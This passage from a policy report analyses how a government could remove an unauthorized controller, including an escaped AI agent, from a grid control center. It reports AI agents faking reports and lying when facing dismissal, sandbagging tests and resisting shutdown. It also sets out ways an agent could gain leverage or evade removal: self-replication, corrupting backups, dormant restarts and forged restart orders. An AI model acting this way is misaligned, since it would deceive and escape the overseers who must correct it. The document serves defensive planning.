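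The Ukrainian attack is the closest precedent for the human intruders in version B of the captured control center. The attackers hit three regional distribution companies within half an hour. According to an analysis by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, the attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours. Later statements indicated that the attack had also affected other parts of the grid. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* puts the longest outages at six hours.

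The companies restored power within hours because their staff could operate the network by hand. Restoring normal control took far longer, and at the end of February 2016 American officials reported that the companies were still running their networks under constraints. For those two months customers had electricity, but the companies were less able to deal with a second attack or a storm.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, is a useful comparison because the same attack hit every part of its business. According to Hydro, four of its five business areas kept producing at close to normal levels, using labor-intensive manual procedures. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, makes shaped aluminum products. Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M* reports that a week after the attack, Extruded Solutions was back to 70–80% of normal production, except for its Building Systems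 unit, which was almost at a standstill. Hydro estimated that the first full week cost it 300–350 million Norwegian kroner ($35–41 million) and reported no safety incidents.

On April 5, Norsk Hydro said that most operations were at or near normal, but that the attack was still delaying billing and reporting (Winant (2019), in *Norsk Hydro's production near normal after cyber attack*). A company can delay invoices for a few weeks without much harm, but a grid control center must keep the grid balanced without interruption.

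Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, stopped its own operations without a government order. The shutdown caused serious disruption in the fuel market, but no spills. In May 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, proposed to fine the company for having no plan for manual operation.

Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* objects that the fine may distort PHMSA's mandate to keep pipelines safe. A stopped pipeline is not leaking, and running a complicated one by hand might be more dangerous than leaving it idle. The objection is reasonable if safety means only the safety of the pipeline. A regulator that also cares about the people who need the fuel has reason to require a plan for manual operation, although Congress might have to give it that job explicitly.

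Colonial's customers could also draw on fuel already in storage tanks, which made a shutdown of several days bearable. Most grids store very little electricity compared with what their customers use, so a blackout could follow within minutes if a control center stopped balancing supply and demand.

### What fallback operation needs

To keep a hub running by hand or on separate systems, an operator needs five things:

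- Staff who can run the hub without its usual software, in large enough numbers to work in shifts. The foreman at Nantes was willing to help but did not know how the train's brakes worked.
- Manual controls that work at the equipment itself and can make it ignore remote commands.
- Communications that the controller cannot reach. During the Ukrainian attack, the hackers flooded the companies' customer service lines with calls so that customers could not report outages.
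- Spare equipment, along with offline copies of software and records. Perez adds that institutions should test whether they can actually restore those copies.
- Drills in which the usual system is really off. The brake test at Nantes misled the engineer because the air brakes were still helping, and a control center would make the same mistake if its software went on correcting errors in the background while the staff practiced.

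All of these cost money every year and bring in no revenue. An operator that automates to save on wages will be tempted to cut the first and the last, because a shortage of practiced staff does not show while the software is working.

### Do utilities already plan for this?

Many utility managers would say they prepared for the loss of their control systems long before anyone worried about AI. Storms, fires and software failures can all disable a control center, so large grid operators keep backup facilities. NERC's reliability standards already cover cyber incident response and recovery. On this view, an automated agent is one more cause of a familiar emergency, and the same fallback plan works whatever the cause.

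Ukraine's experience supports them. The companies there did not need a separate plan for each kind of hacker, because their staff could operate the network no matter what had disabled the computers.

Most plans for losing a control system assume that the operator will get it back. Perez points out that existing continuity rules, including NERC's, are built around recovery targets. If the usual system has become the unauthorized controller, the operator cannot safely return to it until engineers have rebuilt it, which may take much longer than the plan allows. A backup control center may not help if it runs the same software and accepts the same credentials.

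Perez found no continuity rule or AI law that requires hospitals, banks or utilities to be able to provide their services without AI. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act comes closest. It would direct the secretary of homeland security to consider requiring a way to move AI-dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version would be a poor fallback if it had the same flaw. The EU's AI Act lists backup plans only as one way companies may make high-risk systems robust.

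This evidence covers operators' legal duties, not what they can actually do. A grid, water or telephone company may keep experienced crews even if no law requires it, and another may have an approved plan that its staff have never tried. The allegation against Colonial suggests that even the operator of a vital pipeline may have no plan for manual operation. Regulators could learn more by requiring operators to run for a day without their automation and publish how much service they maintained.

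Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a defined minimum of service during an interruption, such as enough to treat the most urgent patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. Each sector would set its own level. The public authority that can order a stop would also need a fallback plan, so that its own work did not depend on the systems it was stopping. A minimum is more realistic than full service, and a government would know in advance roughly how much harm a stop would do.

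### How long could the control center run by hand?

In version C of the captured control center, suppose crews can set the equipment at each substation to ignore the automated agent's remote commands. Once they do, the agent loses control of the switches, and people have to operate them.

The Philippine grid has more than 200 substations. Keeping one person at each of 200 sites around the clock takes 4,200 eight-hour shifts a week, or 840 people working five shifts each. An operator would probably leave the smaller sites unattended and send its best people to the most important ones. Other staff would have to telephone the power plants with instructions. Plants can adjust automatically to small changes in demand, which would give the callers a little time.

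With enough trained staff and working telephones, the center might keep running for weeks, since the Ukrainian companies worked under constraints for at least two months. But those companies ran local distribution networks, while a transmission center has to balance a whole region. Its staff would have less warning of overloads, so they would need to keep more generation in reserve and might have to cut off some customers. If they had never practiced, the first sudden failure of a power plant could black out the region within a day of the controller's removal.

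The share of demand that fallback operation could meet affects what the government can do about the agent. If it could meet 80%, removing the agent would lead to rotating power cuts averaging about five hours a day for each customer, which most people would put up with for a while. If it could meet none, there would be a total blackout until engineers had rebuilt the system. The government might then leave the agent in place as long as the agent kept the electricity flowing, even if it was also stealing money or computing power.

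The agent would have this bargaining power without making a threat, or even knowing it had any. An agent that did know could increase it, for instance by corrupting backup copies or advising managers they no longer needed so many field crews. In version A, the defiant owner could use the same dependence openly by warning that the staff would walk out if the government took over. The wartime seizures seldom ran into this problem because the workers stayed at their jobs.

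The operator can weaken the agent's position by preparing the fallback before cutting the agent off. It would first send crews to the main substations and agree on output with the power plants by telephone, then switch the equipment to local control and cancel the agent's credentials. The agent might notice the preparations. If the agent is already blacking out the region, the operator need not finish preparing before cutting it off, because there is little service left to lose.

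## How long removal takes

An operator that wants to prepare its fallback before cutting off an unauthorized controller needs to know how long the removal will take. No government has publicly taken a grid control center back from a defiant owner or an automated agent, so the best evidence comes from cases that each resemble one part of such a removal.

### Five stages, three controllers

The table applies those cases to the captured control center. The figures are illustrative, and the case behind each one is in parentheses.

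| Stage | Version A: defiant owner | Version B: human intruders | Version C: automated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0 to 0 (Montgomery Ward, whose chairman refused openly) | 30 minutes (Ukraine, 2015) to 300 days (the utility in Littleton) | 1 day (OpenAI's server, June 2026) to 54 days (Medicare portal) |
| Identify | 0 to 0 (Montgomery Ward) | 0 (Hugging Face, which evicted first) to 38 days (Exchange servers, 2021) | 0 to 7 days (both Hugging Face) |
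| Decide | 4 hours (Air Associates, 1941) to 4 days (Gazprom Germania, 2022) | 4 hours to 4 days (same cases as A) | 4 hours (Air Associates) to 8 days (OpenAI's server) |
| Deliver the order | 12 hours (Air Associates) to 1 day (Montgomery Ward, April 1944) | 30 minutes (June 2026 directive) to 36 hours (unread Medicare email) | 30 minutes to 36 hours (same cases as B) |
| Carry it out | 1 hour (Air Associates) to 30 days (S. A. Woods, 1942) | 6 hours (Ukraine) to 365 days (Salt Typhoon) | 1 hour (June 2026 directive) to 24 days (OpenAI, July 2026) |
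| **Total** | 17 hours to 35 days | 11 hours to about 709 days | About 30 hours to about 95 days |

Several figures involve some guesswork. Roosevelt ordered the seizure of Air Associates "within hours", which the table lists as four hours. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 directive, according to a news report that Perez cites, and the split between delivery and compliance is arbitrary. The 300 days in Littleton cover the intruders' whole stay, including some time after the utility learned of them. The figure for Salt Typhoon is a minimum because the FBI still considered the group a threat in February 2026.

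In the slow cases, deciding and delivering take officials little of the total time. They take 5.5 of the 709 days in version B and 5 of the 35 days in version A, where most of the delay comes from finding people to run the plant. In version C they take 9.5 of 95 days. Eight of those days were lost because OpenAI staff had misjudged what the agents were doing, and faster paperwork would not have shortened that delay.

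Deciding takes up a larger share of the total time when the other steps go well. In the fast case of version B, it takes more than a third of the 11 hours, so a government with good monitoring and a prepared operator gains a lot by deciding faster.

The lower total for slow removals in version C does not show that agents are easier to remove than people, because there are few cases so far and the companies involved had detailed records of what their agents had done. Even so, the companies often checked those records late. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face incident became public in July 2026 and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside companies since April. An agent that tried to stay hidden might remain undetected for much longer.

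Adding the stages also assumes that they happen one after another, although an eviction can come before identification, as it did at Hugging Face.

### A controller that comes back

The totals also assume that the state has to remove the controller only once. Some controllers, such as agents that copy themselves to new computers, may re-establish themselves between rounds of orders.

Suppose the agent is running at N sites. A round of orders disables a share p of them, which leaves (1 − p)N. Each surviving site then creates r new ones before the next round, so the total becomes:

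(1 − p)(1 + r)N

The number of sites shrinks only if (1 − p)(1 + r) is below 1.

Take an agent at 1,000 sites and orders that disable 90% of them each time, so that p = 0.9:

- If r = 5, the multiplier is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The number of sites falls to 600, then 360, then 216, and drops below one after 14 rounds.
- If r = 12, the multiplier is 0.1 × 13 = 1.3. The number rises to 1,300, then 1,690, then 2,197, even though officials shut down nine sites out of ten every time.

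With p = 0.9, the break-even point is r = 9, so officials would lose to an agent with r = 12. To win, they would have to disable more than 12 of every 13 sites, or about 92.3%, which is only slightly more than 90%.

Shorter rounds also help, because they leave the surviving copies less time to multiply. If the copies multiply at a steady rate, and increase 13-fold in one round, they would increase about 3.6-fold in a round half as long. With p still at 0.9, the multiplier falls from 1.3 to 0.36. Officials would have to complete every stage of removal in half the time and still reach 90% of the sites.

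The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- The easiest sites to find probably go first, so p may fall from one round to the next.
- Suitable computers and stolen accounts may run out, which would lower r.
- Sites differ in importance. Disabling one large data center might do more than disabling hundreds of rented servers.
- Some copies may be dormant. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a hidden program watches the news and restarts the agent when governments relax their controls.
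- The agent can do serious harm while its numbers are falling.

The condition also shows why the first hours matter. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes control but before it builds spare infrastructure. N is small during that period, so officials may be able to reach every site in a single round.

### Triggers and evidence

A vague trigger, such as the "state of public peril" in section 706, covers dangers that nobody foresaw and leaves little to dispute at the start. It also makes misuse hard to prove. A cautious official may hesitate because the wording doesn't specify when to act.

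A precise trigger, such as a 7% fall in a stock index, leaves much less room for abuse, and a computer can apply it. But the trigger misses anything its drafters did not foresee, and a controller that knows the threshold can stay just below it.

Even a precise trigger may fail if a person has to respond to it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but a study that Perez cites found that they do so only about 3% of the time. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, but the operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The resulting leak killed four workers.

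Regulators with similar facts may also require different amounts of proof before acting. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the model on March 11, the European regulator on March 12 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on March 13. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence. Waiting for investigators to find the cause would have kept the planes flying for months.

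An automated controller may also have falsified the evidence. In one experiment Perez describes, some AI agents facing dismissal from managing simulated finances faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when questioned. In other experiments, models deliberately failed tests of their abilities. A more capable system may also avoid misbehavior it expects people to notice, so a period without warning signs is weak evidence of safety.

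These experiments show what models can do but not how often they do it, since the situations are artificial and the models often identify them as likely tests. In more realistic and harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was one of the least common kinds of misbehavior, at about 16%. Perez thinks an agent more typically drifts gradually, taking one reasonable-looking step after another until it violates a limit. One monitoring program detected about 95% of such violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Officials may therefore intervene too late if they wait for a single dramatic act.

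The best evidence that the control center has been captured would come from instruments the agent cannot alter. A neighboring utility has its own meters on the lines the two grids share, and crews can read equipment at a substation and report by telephone. If those readings don't match the control room's screens, the operator has good reason to isolate the system before anyone knows who or what is responsible.

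### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

Regulators can make some decisions before an emergency by agreeing on a measured condition that will stop a system automatically. American stock exchanges have done this since the crash of October 1987. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets' regulator, oversaw the creation of coordinated trading halts, according to Shearman's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020).

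The halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls in a day. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

On March 9, 2020, as the coronavirus spread, US stock trading lasted less than five minutes before it hit the first circuit-breaker threshold and stopped (Morris 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*). The same threshold halted trading three more times that month. The halts were automatic, so nobody had to find an official, debate the evidence or draft an order. A report on those halts in the SEC's files describes yearly tests in which trading firms check that they can process a halt and resume trading.

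Automatic trading halts suit stock exchanges unusually well because the exchanges measure the index themselves and everyone knows the rule beforehand. A 15-minute pause in trading also does little damage, whereas a grid control center has no equivalent pause.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide circuit breaker does not detect a fault inside one firm. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost control of its order-routing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how.

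Knight had installed new code for a trading program that began that morning. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the software that signalled to the function that an order was complete, without retesting the function.

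When customers' orders reached Knight's eighth server, it kept buying and selling. While trying to fill 212 orders, the software made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight stopped it after about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Removal took about two and a quarter hours, counting from the first email.

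The staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. They were looking for the cause while the software was still connected to the market, and Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied on people watching a screen and could not stop new orders.

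Knight was well placed to handle this emergency because it owned the servers, employed the engineers and faced no opponent. A simple automatic check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it might have limited the loss to a small fraction of its actual size. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

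An automatic stop nearly eliminates the deciding and delivering stages. At a control center, it might disconnect an automated system that tried to open an implausible number of switches within a minute. That would save more than four hours in the fast case of version C, but no time if the agent could alter the trigger or disable the disconnection.

OpenAI's planned automatic shutdowns rely on an AI monitor that reads the agents' step-by-step reasoning, according to Axios. This reasoning can reveal an agent's intentions before it acts on them. But the agent writes the reasoning itself, and Perez reports that researchers consider it a fragile source of evidence that may disappear. A limit on what the agent can do to physical equipment does not depend on this reasoning.

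Frequent checks can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a control center tests for an unauthorized controller once a minute, and the test gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 runs. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the center would stop by mistake about five times a year. If a real capture happened once in 50 years, the center would have roughly 260 false stops for every real capture.

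Requiring two independent tests to agree would almost eliminate the false alarms. But tests that use the same sensors often fail together, and requiring agreement would let an agent prevent a stop by fooling only one test.

People also trigger stops for no good reason. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. That is tolerable for an alarm that may save a life. A false stop that blacked out a region would do far more harm, and staff who had been through several might disable the mechanism.

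Gruetzemacher favors automatic stops for accidents but thinks they are generally unsuitable for large-scale shutdowns of critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. He wants such shutdowns to require highly reliable evidence and approval from the highest political level. He also wants a broken or compromised stop mechanism to leave the system disconnected, which would be safe for a control center only if its fallback worked.

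A government can also authorize a person in advance to act. The law might allow the shift engineer to switch substations to local control when two separate measurements disagree with the center's screens, and require the engineer to tell the energy ministry immediately. This would be slower than an automatic stop, but the engineer could recognize a faulty sensor or a planned test.

### Acting before a court hearing

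A court hearing before every stop would protect operators from mistakes, but it would also give the controller time. American law lets many agencies act first and defend their decisions later. Perez finds such powers in aviation, railways, environmental protection and export control, among other fields. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue an emergency order lasting up to 60 days when going to court first is impractical. But if a workplace safety inspector finds an imminent danger, the Labor Department must ask a judge to close the plant.

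The argument for acting before a hearing is strongest when the harm is fast and hard to reverse and the intervention is easy to undo. Isolating a control center's software for a day meets these conditions if staff can run the grid without it. A company's owner has a much better claim to an early hearing when the state takes over the company for a year, which does not meet them. In the *Youngstown* case, the steel companies waited 55 days for a final ruling.

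Review after the fact may also come too late to repair a mistake. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with much the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, since the judge had blocked only the first order. By then rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

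The June 2026 directive also took longer to undo than to impose. Anthropic did not restore Fable 5 worldwide until July 1, 19 days after the directive. A power to shut down a service before review therefore needs a fast process for restoring it.

### The case against broad emergency powers

Critics of emergency powers worry more about presidents who find the powers convenient than about honest mistakes. Healy writes in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* that the Brennan Center has counted more than 130 powers a president can use after declaring a national emergency, most of which need little more than a signature.

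In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said of the declaration, "I didn't need to do this" (Goitein 2025). In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center, contrasts this with the declarations after the September 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, which responded to sudden events.

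Two publications from the libertarian Cato Institute raised the same concern about AI policy in October 2026. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, argues that fear of AI catastrophes could normalize emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected speech.

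Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has made a similar complaint about emergency powers in general, criticizing a situation in which "everything is an emergency" (Somin 2026, *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*).

Frazier's concern conflicts directly with the need to remove an agent quickly. If an agent can do its damage in minutes or spread within hours, officials who must wait for actual harm will often be too late. But if they may act on a prediction, a president could describe almost any advanced model as a threat. A narrower power would reduce the conflict by letting officials act on strong signs of an unauthorized controller at a particular hub, without letting them restrict a whole industry because one of its products might someday be dangerous.

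### Expiry, review and authentication

Congress tried to control presidential emergency declarations with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, each declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*, Congress passed a bipartisan resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition.

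Most reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it:

- The Cato Institute proposes that declarations expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress vote again on any renewal each year.
- The ARTICLE ONE Act would have allowed 30 days. House and Senate committees approved it in December 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress when Schmidt, in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, discussed it.
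- Kentucky's limit on a governor's disaster orders is also 30 days unless the legislature extends them. Schwab (2026) counts sixteen states that have recently shifted emergency power from governors to legislatures.

A 20-day limit is long enough for the fast removals in all three versions of the captured control center, but not for the slow ones, in which just carrying out the order takes at least 24 days. In those cases Congress would have to vote while the controller was still in place, but it would have little reason to refuse if the danger was real.

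Changing the National Emergencies Act would leave some emergency powers untouched. The energy secretary can use section 202(c) without a presidential declaration, and section 215A has its own trigger. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues that several American emergency powers need reform, and each may need its own expiry date.

Prompt review would limit mistakes during those first weeks. A judge could hear the operator within a few days while the order stayed in force, and could require fresh evidence before officials repeated an order the court had rejected. A proposal in the Yale Journal on Regulation would give courts a test for judging emergency measures. Its defenders would limit it to stable democracies with active courts and clear end dates, in response to critics who call it a license for autocracy. Those conditions matter because review by the officials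 who issued the order would add delay without much protection.

Operators also need to know that an order is genuine. The government could give each hub a list of officials who may issue orders, a digital key to check their signatures, and a separate telephone line for calling them back. Operators should practice these checks before an emergency so that the checks add only minutes to delivery.

An order to restart needs at least as much checking as an order to stop, because an evicted agent could forge a restart order to regain its access. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who heard a warning charge explode had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. A control center could apply the same principle by keeping a disconnected system off until it received an authenticated order to reconnect it.
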